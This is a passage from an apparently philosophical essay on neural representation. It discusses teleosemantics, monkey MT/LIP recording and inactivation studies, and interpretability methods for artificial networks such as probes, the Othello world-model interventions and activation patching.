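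So Shea accepts that a newly formed swamp system represents nothing. He considers this easier to accept than standard teleosemantics, on which such a system would represent nothing even after a long life. On his theory, a system starts to gain content as soon as it learns or does something that helps it survive. He also leaves open whether a swamp human might have thoughts from the beginning, because she may be conscious and is far more complex than the systems his theory covers. Leaving this open makes the theory more believable, but it also means he gives no verdict on the case that troubles people most.

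The bare criterion gives the same result at every stage. Setting t to 7 sends the copied device to 7 metres both in its first minute and after its hundredth recharge. Its insides may not have changed in between, and a critic could reasonably complain that in that case the recharges shouldn't matter. Shea can answer that they matter to what we are explaining, because in the first minute we can ask only where the device will go, but later we can also ask whether it went wrong.

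Shea rejects a forward-looking account of success, on which an outcome counts as a success if it would help the system survive. His reason is that almost any outcome would help in some circumstances, and we can tell only from the past which circumstances are relevant. Idle beliefs raised the same difficulty, because every state would affect behaviour under some condition or other.

### Content as a gloss

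Egan thinks philosophers give content too large a role in explanation. On her view, a computational theory of vision or movement explains a capacity by describing which mathematical function a mechanism computes and which physical states carry out the computation. When researchers add that these states represent edges or prey, they are providing a gloss that connects the computation to the task they want to understand. She accepts that the states are real and have effects, but denies that their everyday contents are a further part of the mechanism.

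She can therefore accept the soprano's lesson that content itself doesn't cause anything, since it was never supposed to. A mechanism that detects sharp changes in brightness might compute the same function if it were connected to an ear. Researchers would then describe its states as representing features of sounds, although nothing inside it had changed.

This also makes the duplicates much less difficult to explain. Swampman's visual system computes whatever the original's does. If it helps to say that the original represents a ball's position when she catches it, it helps just as much to say this about the copy, and no hidden fact could make one description true and the other false. Stich's question about the rat can be answered in a similar way. Someone studying the rat's eyes may say that C represents the light, while someone studying how it feeds may say that C represents the chance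 of food.

The disadvantage is that mistakes then depend on researchers' purposes too. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its brain has misrepresented the pellet as food if we want to know how frogs feed, but has correctly represented a small dark moving thing if we want to know what its eyes detect. Many people would accept this for a frog, but few would accept that their own beliefs about their children are true or false only relative to someone else's research. A researcher's purpose is also about something, such as how frogs feed. If its content is a gloss too, the regress that threatened the shepherd's stones returns.

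## Neurons in the monkey brain: recording against stimulating

We can stipulate what happens when someone changes an internal state in an imaginary device or a swamp-made visitor, but with a real brain someone has to do the experiment. Neuroscientists have done many experiments on how monkeys judge motion. Some recorded from neurons to find out what their activity covaries with, and others stimulated or silenced neurons to find out what they do. In one important case, the neurons that covaried most closely with the monkeys' choices were not the ones whose silencing most impaired their judgments.

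### A noisy cloud of dots

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, describe the task that many of these experiments use:

1. A monkey fixes its gaze on a point on a screen.
2. A cloud of dots appears to one side for a second or two. Each dot lasts only briefly before another replaces it. At 50% correlation, half of the replacements appear a fixed distance away in the same direction, such as up, and the rest appear at random.
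3. The dots vanish and two lights come on, one for each possible direction. The monkey looks at one of them and gets a drink if it chose correctly.

At 100% correlation all the dots move in the same direction, and at 0% there is no overall direction of motion. The monkey's threshold is the correlation at which it chooses correctly 82% of the time.

Let X be the direction and strength of the motion, S the firing of some group of neurons, and B the light the monkey looks at. Researchers have mostly studied S in two areas. In the middle temporal area (MT), which processes vision, over 90% of neurons respond most strongly to motion in a particular direction. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), many neurons fire while the monkey is preparing to look at a particular place.

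A single MT neuron can carry a lot of information about the dots. Newsome and colleagues compared one neuron's firing with that of a hypothetical neuron that preferred the opposite direction, and calculated how often the more active of the two would indicate the right answer. This rule reached the 82% threshold at a correlation of 4.4%, while the monkey needed 6.1% on the same displays. But this shows only that the neuron's firing covaries with the motion, and the monkey's brain might not use that neuron.

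### Adding motion with an electrode

To test whether MT matters for judging motion, the researchers injected a toxin that destroyed two or three square millimetres of it. The next day, the monkey's motion thresholds were three to eight times higher in the half of the visual field opposite the damage. They were unchanged in the other half, and the monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stripes as well as before. The damage had therefore affected its judgement of motion, not just its alertness.

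MT meets the bare criterion, but this result doesn't show what its neurons represent. As Newsome and colleagues point out, MT might only supply a steady, nonspecific drive to another area that determines direction, just as a power switch lets a heater run but doesn't set the temperature.

Stimulation gives a better test than recording. MT neurons that prefer similar directions lie together in columns, so a weak current through a fine electrode can excite a cluster of neurons that all prefer, say, upward motion. In *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992) applied 10 microamps at 200 pulses a second on half the trials, for as long as the dots were visible. On those trials, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. The experiment used displays near the monkeys' threshold, where a small influence can change the choice.

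A nonspecific drive would not favour one direction over the other. The recordings had suggested what the neurons represent, and the intervention changed behaviour as we would expect if they do represent it. This is much better evidence than the damage alone provides.

As with the thermostat's strip, it is still unclear whether a monkey that looks at the upper light has a state that means "the dots are moving up" or one that means "look up". Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready, and found that stimulating MT sped up choices of the direction the stimulated neurons prefer and slowed choices of the opposite one. The slowing suggests that the current adds to evidence the brain is still weighing, rather than simply triggering an eye movement. It doesn't rule out an instruction, because a weak urge to look up might also delay a look down. An experimenter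 could better distinguish the two meanings by training the monkey to report upward motion by looking left.

### Silencing MT and LIP

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared MT with LIP in two monkeys. The monkeys judged the overall direction of a noisy display, which in most of the experiments consisted of small patches of drifting stripes instead of dots.

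In recordings, LIP appeared to be where the decision happened. While the monkey watched the display, LIP neurons' firing gradually rose or fell, and it changed faster when the motion was stronger, as if the neurons were adding up evidence. Their firing also predicted the monkey's choices when the display had no expected net motion. Katz and colleagues measured this by repeating identical displays of this kind and sorting the trials by the monkey's choice. A neuron's choice probability is the chance that it fired more on a random trial with one choice than on a random trial with the other, so 0.5 means no relation. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

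The researchers then infused muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and used electrodes to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing. They described the monkeys' choices with a curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

Here P is the probability of choosing one of the two directions, and x is the strength of the motion, positive in that direction and negative in the other. The slope β measures how strongly choices depend on the motion, and α measures any bias towards one answer.

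Silencing MT in six sessions reduced the slope by 68.5% on average. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced it by only 3.7%, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change, and they found no bias either. For example, suppose a monkey normally has a slope of 2 and no bias. The last row uses an invented shift to show the effect of stimulating MT neurons that prefer the positive direction.

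| | Chooses positive direction at x = −1 | At x = 0 | At x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (β = 2, α = 0) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| MT silenced (β = 0.63, α = 0) | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| LIP silenced (β = 1.93, α = 0) | 13% | 50% | 87% |
| MT stimulated (β = 2, α = −0.5) | 27% | 73% | 95% |

Silencing MT makes the monkey worse at telling directions of motion apart, while stimulating it biases the monkey's choices towards one direction. Silencing LIP barely affects the choices, even though the activity of LIP neurons covaried with them more closely than that of MT neurons.

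One explanation is that LIP receives signals about a decision made elsewhere. LIP's activity and the monkey's choice would then have a common cause. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented*, similarly warn that choice probabilities may reflect signals returning from later stages of processing. They recorded from areas other than LIP while monkeys judged their own motion. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* tries to separate the two possibilities by measuring choice signals in visual areas before and after silencing the neurons there.

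An earlier study found that stimulating LIP did affect monkeys' decisions. Katz and colleagues reply that current can also activate connected areas. If so, the stimulation could have changed the choice without acting through LIP, which means it was not surgical.

Silencing LIP did affect behaviour in a second task, in which the monkeys saw two targets and could look at either. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. LIP therefore meets the bare criterion, but the result is poor evidence that its activity represents the direction of motion, because the second task involved no motion to judge. The behaviour that changes has to be relevant to what the state supposedly represents.

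### A bias that wore off

Katz and colleagues accepted that other areas might compensate when LIP was silenced. They looked for signs of this and found no improvement within or across sessions. In six further experiments, they put both targets on the affected side to limit help from the other hemisphere, and still found no clear effect. But in their main experiments, the silenced neurons' part of the visual field contained only a target, and they suggested putting the motion there.

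In *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions* (2019), Zhou and Freedman found that silencing LIP impaired decisions more when the motion was in the affected part of the visual field than when the targets were. LIP may therefore contribute more to judging what the monkey sees than to choosing where it looks.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, returned to placing a target on the affected side, but silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as the earlier studies. Two of their four monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they chose correctly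 about 60% of the time when the correct target was on the affected side, and 80–100% when it was on the other side.

The bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500, though the neurons were still silent. It also weakened over successive sessions in the three monkeys given muscimol. The fourth monkey received a different treatment, at varying doses, and showed no clear change between sessions.

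These results may explain why Katz and colleagues found no effect, but averaging over a session can't be the only reason. If a bias fell steadily from the first trial to zero at trial 500, its average over 409 trials, the median length of Katz's sessions, would still be 59% of its initial size. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies silenced too few of the relevant neurons, which left a weaker bias and let nearby neurons compensate faster. They also think that Katz's conspicuous moving patches may have given monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time.

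As with the shepherd's backup baskets, LIP's failure to meet a strict test of necessity is therefore weak evidence that it has no role. A brain is harder to test than the baskets because it can reorganise during the experiment, so the experimenter may need to look at the first few trials, before the animal has found another way to do the task.

But the bias doesn't show that LIP represents accumulated evidence. It could also occur if silencing LIP made one target less noticeable or less attractive. By the end of the experiment, the bias in the motion task had faded, but two of the monkeys still strongly preferred the unaffected side in a simpler test, where they chose between treats on either side. The same neglect could explain both results. A wrong choice in the motion task earned no drink, whereas either choice in the simpler test earned a treat, so the monkeys may have learned to correct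 for the neglect only in the motion task.

Other areas could compensate when LIP is silenced. In the preprint *Frontal Eye Field Leads a Distributed Oculomotor Circuit for Abstract Categorical Decisions*, Zhu, Shirhatti and colleagues (2026) recorded from LIP and two other areas at once while monkeys sorted motion into categories. Category information appeared first in the frontal eye field, which helps control gaze, then in the superior colliculus, and last in LIP. Silencing the frontal eye field impaired both the monkeys' categorisation and their choices of where to look. However, LIP was the first of the three to carry information about the visual stimulus, so it may contribute before the decision is made.

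### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Even a precise intervention with a large effect can mislead. In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They then disabled its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one game from working.

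Calling any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake. A transistor might be part of a circuit that adds numbers, and one game might need that circuit for a calculation that the other two don't perform. If more games were tested, the transistor would probably no longer seem special to *Donkey Kong*. Its importance to that game also wouldn't show that it represents anything in the game, such as a barrel or the player's score.

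The same warning applies to part of the evidence about MT. Damage to MT impaired judgements of motion but not of stripes, but this compares only two tasks, while the chip study compared three games. The stimulation results are more convincing because they depend on what the neurons respond to, and not just on which task fails without them. We could do a similar test on the chip. Suppose the number stored at one memory location always matched the number of lives the player had left, and changing it from 3 to 2 made the game behave as if the player had two lives. It would then be reasonable to say that this location represented the number of lives, even though each of its transistors is just a switch.

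### Covariation, causal role and purpose

Kording later helped to write a set of requirements for neural representation. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, propose four criteria for saying that neural activity N represents some feature F of the world:

1. Correspondence: N correlates with F.
2. Causing behaviour: N's correspondence with F plays a causal part in behaviour related to F.
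3. Exclusivity: N has a distinctive causal role, so that blocking N blocks the behaviour it makes possible.
4. Teleology: N has a purpose, which determines when it is misrepresenting F.

On the first two criteria, MT does well. LIP clearly meets the first, while the evidence on the second is mixed.

The third criterion, meant to exclude mere relays, seems too strict. Monkeys with a small MT injury recovered within a week of daily practice, and another monkey partly recovered after complete damage to MT on one side. Other pathways can therefore perform some of MT's functions. Baker and colleagues argue that if either of two groups of neurons could drive the behaviour alone, there is little reason to call either one "the" representation. Each could still be a representation, as each of the shepherd's baskets seemed to be. Their published version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*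 (2022), keeps correlation, causal role and purpose, but no longer lists exclusivity as a separate requirement.

Errors make sense only relative to what the neurons are for. If the dots drift down and the current makes the monkey choose "up", MT has misrepresented the motion only if its neurons' job is to register what is in front of the monkey, as with the match under the thermostat's strip. The stimulation experiment doesn't establish that they have that job.

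Purpose can also help us choose between possible contents of a representation. Many animals flee from a dark shape that grows larger. The neurons involved may correlate best with the expanding shape, but Baker and colleagues think we usually suppose that the animal represents something dangerous, because expanding patterns of light are harmless in themselves. They think purposes are fairly easy to identify in simple cases, such as a worm following a chemical towards food. Purposes are harder to identify in the primary visual cortex, where different researchers think the goal is to save energy, recognise objects or estimate certainty.

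Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, divide covariation more finely. They propose four dimensions:

- Sensitivity is how much the neural response r tells us about a feature s, as a share of our uncertainty about s: I(s; r)/H(s).
- Specificity is how much of the variation in the response the feature explains: I(s; r)/H(r).
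- Invariance is how little the response depends on other features.
- Functionality is whether the rest of the brain uses the response.

Suppose dots drift up or down equally often, and a neuron has four equally common firing rates. The two lower rates occur only with downward motion and the two higher ones only with upward motion. The response gives us the full one bit of information about direction, so its sensitivity is 1/1 = 1. But the response has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of variation, so its specificity is only 1/2. If the brightness of the dots accounts for the rest of the variation, the neuron is also not invariant to brightness.

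A high score for sensitivity can still be misleading. Pohl and colleagues imagine testing which brain areas represent the ripeness of an apple. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red, neurons that respond to colour will seem to respond to ripeness, so the researchers need to include some ripe green apples. An area that picks up activity from its neighbours, or that monitors the participant's own behaviour, could also carry information about ripeness that isn't used to decide whether to eat the apple. The same could be true of LIP if it only registers a decision made elsewhere, though the later experiments make this less likely.

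### What researchers mean by "represents"

Many neuroscientists use the word "representation" without checking all these conditions. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* found that all but one of the authors who replied thought a neural representation needed both a neural part and an environmental part, but otherwise their definitions varied widely.

Favela and Machery surveyed a larger group in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). They received 736 completed surveys but excluded some from the analysis. Participants read about brain activity that occurred when people saw faces, then rated six descriptions of it on a seven-point scale. Three of these were that the activity "represents" the faces, is "about" them or "identifies" them. The other three were that it "responds to" them, "processes" them or "carries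 information about" them.

Nearly all the participants believed that cognition involves representations. Yet on average, neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity they read about represented faces. They were more willing to say that it responded to faces, processed them or carried information about them. Their answers about representation clustered around the middle of the scale, so the neutral average did not come from two opposed groups.

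Favela and Machery also varied the evidence:

- It made little difference whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole brain area.
- Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if the area responded only to faces and not also to houses. For neuroscientists, the difference was too small to be conclusive.
- Telling participants that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether they said "represents".
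- When an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house.

The third result suggests that the bare criterion doesn't capture how scientists already use the word. If it did, evidence of a causal role should have made them more willing to apply it. But participants read only that the area was part of a network, not that anyone had stimulated or silenced it, so their answers don't show how they would interpret the experiments on MT.

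The last result is also less surprising than it seems, because participants had no evidence that the person mistook the house for a face. A single stray response might be noise, or the area might sometimes respond to houses. Participants might have been more willing to call the response a misrepresentation if the person had also reported seeing a face.

Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation may be too imprecise, and considered reforming or abandoning it. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reply that scientists often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, and that defining a term too early can suggest precision that doesn't exist. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, Favela and Machery have since suggested that some variation in the word's use might be acceptable and might even help people in different fields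 communicate.

That tolerance works best when researchers also report which kind of evidence they have. Two neuroscientists could agree that LIP's choice probability is 0.70 and that the bias fades by trial 500, yet disagree about whether LIP represents the evidence for a choice, because one requires only covariation and the other requires a causal role. Baker and colleagues recommend describing results as correlational or causal when an experiment has established nothing more.

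## Artificial neural networks: reading a state against changing it

An artificial neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another, layer by layer. Researchers can record every unit and rerun the network from exactly the same starting state, neither of which is possible with a monkey's brain. For each input, the numbers in a layer form a list called an activation vector. An experimenter can record this list, overwrite any part of it, let the later layers run, and then rerun the same input without the change. She can therefore measure the natural direct and indirect effects that nobody can observe in a human trial.

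People who build networks often call every activation vector a "representation". This is even looser than the bare criterion, because the vector doesn't have to affect anything. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes this usage from that of philosophers of cognitive science, who say what a state represents in order to explain how a system does a task or why it fails.

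### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the activation vector alone. For example, they might use one to study whether a language model, a network that predicts the next word in a text, registers whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

1. They run the model on many sentences and record the activation vector for each.
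2. They label each sentence "singular" or "plural".
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from some of the vectors, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. They test the probe on the remaining vectors.

A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and picks the label with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of units, so it can also detect combinations of numbers that a weighted sum cannot.

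A successful probe shows that the vector carries information about the property. If Z is the property and h the vector, the information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), and the probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h). If half the sentences are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences is evidence that the vector carries at least 0.8 bits. A failed probe shows much less, because the vector may carry the information in a form that this probe can't read. In his survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Yonatan Belinkov warns that it is also less obvious than it seems what we can infer from a probe's success.

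A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information, just as the forester reading a tree's age from its rings doesn't show that the tree uses them. The probe may also be computing the property itself. An early layer of a language model preserves much of the text, so a powerful enough probe could work out many properties that the model never computes. One way to check for this is to probe an untrained network with random weights. If the probe does just as well there, training has added nothing that the probe needed.

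### A network trained on Othello moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) both read and changed a network's internal state, in an experiment that has become a standard example. They trained a small network with the same design as the early GPT language models to continue records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it encloses at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour.

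The network received only lists of moves, such as "E6", with no board and no rules. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

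They then trained probes to read whether each tile was black, white or empty. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe was barely better than the linear one, so it couldn't decode the board from the traces of the moves in that network. Training had put the board into a form that the nonlinear probe could decode.

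To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed it. Suppose there is a black disc on D6, a white disc on E6 and nothing on F6. Black can play F6, because the move encloses the white disc. If E6 were black, there would be nothing to enclose along that row. To make this change inside the network, they adjusted the activation vector x in small steps until the probe read E6 as black:

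x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the step size. Changing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers still used unaltered activations and could restore the original disc. The researchers therefore repeated the change in every layer from a chosen one to the last.

They did this for 1,000 positions that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it couldn't. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors any legal moves left out and any illegal moves included. The average was 0.12 errors for the reachable boards and 0.06 for the unreachable ones. Without the intervention, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59, because the network was still predicting moves for the original board.

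Almost any unit in a network can meet the bare criterion, since setting it to some value will usually change the output. The Othello result is much more informative because the predictions changed to the moves that the altered board allowed. The experiments that stimulated area MT were informative in a similar way, but the Othello experiment tested thousands of changes, each with its own predicted result.

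### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form, but linear probes trained to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99.6% accuracy. Those trained to read whether a disc was black or white reached only 75%.

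A nonlinear probe can recover a disc's colour by combining whether it belongs to the current player with whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot recover the colour from those two variables. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Black discs therefore include both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while white discs include both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no weighted sum of m and t can separate the two groups.

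Nanda and colleagues could then change the board by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the direction that their probe used for "mine". This gave an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the original method. They could also remove a disc by adding the direction for "empty", with 0.02 errors.

The original intervention worked even though it labelled discs "black" or "white", and the labels "mine" and "yours" fit the network more simply. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes who owns it, so both descriptions predict the same legal moves. The experiment showed that the network used information about the board, but not whether a state's content was "black" or "mine". The linear probes are evidence for "mine", provided that the network reads its own states in a simple way.

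Nanda and colleagues also found that the network probably doesn't rely only on its board representation to predict legal moves. From around the 30th move, the network often had the correct set of moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the whole board. Near the end of a game most empty tiles are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet changing the represented board still changed the predictions in the second half of games, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 when the researchers changed nothing. The board representation therefore seems to be one of several mediators.

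In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples. The models had also learned very similar features, which makes it less likely that the first result was a quirk of one network. However, high accuracy at reading the board is still evidence that the models contain information about it, not that they use that information.

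*MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules of the game so that the same list of moves leads to different boards. In ordinary Othello, the same moves always produce the same board, which makes it hard to tell whether a state tracks the moves or the board. When the rules change, a state that tracks only the moves should stay the same, whereas a state that tracks the board should change. *MetaOthello* also reports growing agreement on defining a "world model" as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. This definition concerns only the information a state contains, so a state could meet it without affecting a single move.

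### Harding's three conditions

Harding asks for more than either a successful probe or a change in output. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property, relative to some task, if it meets three conditions, each with its own test:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property on new inputs |
| Use: the system uses that information to do the task | Removing the information makes the output worse in the expected way |
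| Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property | Correcting them on an input where the system fails improves the output in the expected way |

She doesn't offer these as a full definition of representation, because philosophers who accept all three still disagree about the details.

The test of use needs an intervention that removes one piece of information and leaves the rest alone. Let g be a probe and a(h) the activation vector after the intervention. For every successful probe that is a plausible guide to how the later layers read the vector, the intervention must raise the uncertainty of its predictions:

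H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

If a probe assigns a 99% probability to a subject being singular, its uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. An intervention that lowers that probability to 50% raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. The predictions of probes for other properties must stay almost the same. Otherwise, an intervention meant to remove information about number might also scramble the grammar of the sentence, and the output would get worse because of that rather than the loss of number information.

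Requiring behaviour to change "in the expected way" also rules out irrelevant damage. Suppose a language model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about number changes both to 50%, this is good evidence that the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse for the task, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

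Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, an experimenter pushes the activations towards "noun", again without disturbing other properties. If a probe had given "noun" a probability of 20%, the correction might raise it to 90%. If the explanation is right, the model will then give a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical.

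The Othello network does well on the first two conditions. The researchers replaced information about a tile instead of removing it, but the output changed as it should if the network uses that information. Testing the third condition would require positions where the network predicts an illegal move and a probe finds a wrong disc in its internal board state. The network trained on random games makes too few mistakes for this to be convenient, but Li and colleagues also trained one on championship games, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. If correcting the wrong discs removed many of those errors, they would count as misrepresentation by Harding's test.

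*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but leaves out the third, misrepresentation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so the conditions for diagnosing representations need not include misrepresentation. This is reasonable, because a state that meets the first two conditions will seldom fail the third. If a state carries imperfect information that the system uses for a task, some failures will usually happen because the state is wrong. Testing for misrepresentation is still useful for explaining a particular failure, which is Harding's main reason for including it.

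Harding's account also depends on a task that someone specifies. The same activations could be right relative to one task and wrong relative to another, as the thermostat's strip was right about its own temperature and wrong about the room's. She made the account depend on a task to avoid settling whether a network's states mean anything apart from how people interpret them.

### Is the Othello network's board only a mediator?

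That question comes up in a recent special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, which its editors, Sprevak and Fallon, summarise in *Intro to the Symposium*. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue there that states of large language models can have content of their own without a body or senses. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI researchers' concept of representation differs fundamentally from cognitive science's in how it treats content, misrepresentation and use.

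In the same issue, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that neuroscientists overstate what they gain by calling a neural state a representation, because describing it as a causal mediator would explain and predict just as much. Krakauer and Ramsey want stronger evidence, for example about how later and more complex processes use the state. Someone could raise the same objection about the Othello network. We could say that certain activations vary with a disc on E6 and affect which moves the network predicts, without saying they represent the disc.

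But unlike a gun's firing pin, the state for E6 has no fixed effect on the output. If there is a white disc on E6, Black can play on F6 if it is empty and there is a black disc on D6, or on E7 if it is empty and there is a black disc on E5. The network's later layers must therefore combine the state for E6 with the states for other tiles to get the moves right. This makes the state decouplable from any one behaviour, although Ward requires this only of directive states, and the state for E6 looks more like a description.

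It is less clear what such a description would be about, because a program generated the 20 million random games and nobody played them on a physical board. The most natural answer is that the states are about positions in a game, as a chess player's thoughts can be about a position that has never occurred.

### Waking an idle pathway

Even an intervention that changes the output as expected can mislead. Researchers often use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For example, they record some of a language model's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then copy them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activations seem to carry the landmark's location.

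The part can be a whole layer or a single direction, which is a weighted mixture of many units. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong when the part is a direction. Their example is a network that has three middle units and outputs a copy of its input. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit therefore has no effect on the output, the second could affect it but is always zero, and the output comes entirely from the third.

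Suppose the network runs on 1, and an experimenter copies in activity from a run on 5:

| What she copies | Middle units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| An equal mixture of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ along the mixed direction only because their first units differ. But moving the activations along this direction changes both units by 2, so the second unit is no longer zero and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The experimenter would conclude that the mixed direction carries the input, although one of its units has no effect on the output and the other normally never changes.

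Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* notes that a medium can vary in more ways than the system's operations respond to. The first unit varies with the input, but nothing in the network responds to it.

We might try to repair the test by allowing only settings that the system enters by itself. This excludes setting the second unit to 2, but it doesn't exclude changing the mixed direction if we consider that direction alone, because its new value is one it had in the run on 5. The whole state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in normal operation, so the restriction has to apply to the entire state and not just to the part the experimenter changes. But that would also exclude the unreachable boards that made the Othello result so convincing, because the network would never meet them in ordinary use.

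Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, an early language model. They gave it sentences to finish, such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and looked for where it stores the order of the two names. They searched one layer for the direction that, when copied, did most to make the model prefer the wrong name. Copying this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but copying the whole layer increased that preference by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the model's output, copying it cut the preference by only 13.5%. Copying a direction they found elsewhere in the model cut the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and still cut it by 127.5% after the ineffective part was removed. They consider this second direction a genuine representation.

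Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024, and the small network illustrates one way to dispute it. Makelov and colleagues concede that the division of its units into working, idle and disconnected depends on how we describe the network. We can instead split the middle units into the mixed direction and everything else. On this description, the mixed direction carries the signal, because for an input x it contributes x to the output, while the effects of the rest cancel out to zero. Makelov and colleagues reply that redescribing a real model this way would mean mixing activity from separate components. They also think it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of signals that exactly cancel.

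### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how one direction can have a bigger effect than its whole layer. If we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a bigger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2, if the effects added up exactly, the rest of the layer would have to change the preference by about 55 percentage points the other way, since 46.7 − 54.7 = −8.

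If researchers choose a direction for its effect on the output, a large effect may reflect that choice more than it reflects the network. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying it changes the output as much as possible or makes a chosen answer as likely as possible. In one example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, a model judges a film review. Copying its entire last state from another review has the same effect as replacing the review, because nothing can bypass that state. Copying a single learned direction has three times the effect. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input rather than to maximise its own effect, most of the excess disappeared. They suggest always comparing a learned direction with a copy of the whole state, which involves no training and so shows what the network itself produces.

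The Othello experiment is less exposed to this criticism. Li and colleagues trained their probes to read the board from the network's activations, then changed the activations until the probes read a different board. They didn't choose the direction of the change for its effect on the predicted moves, so the match between the moves and the altered board is harder to dismiss. They tried starting the change at different layers and reported the best result, but choosing among a few layers gives much less freedom than training a direction on the output.

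### A map that can find any algorithm

To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers first map the network's states to values of the algorithm's variables. They then change the state that corresponds to one variable and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it does so reliably, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

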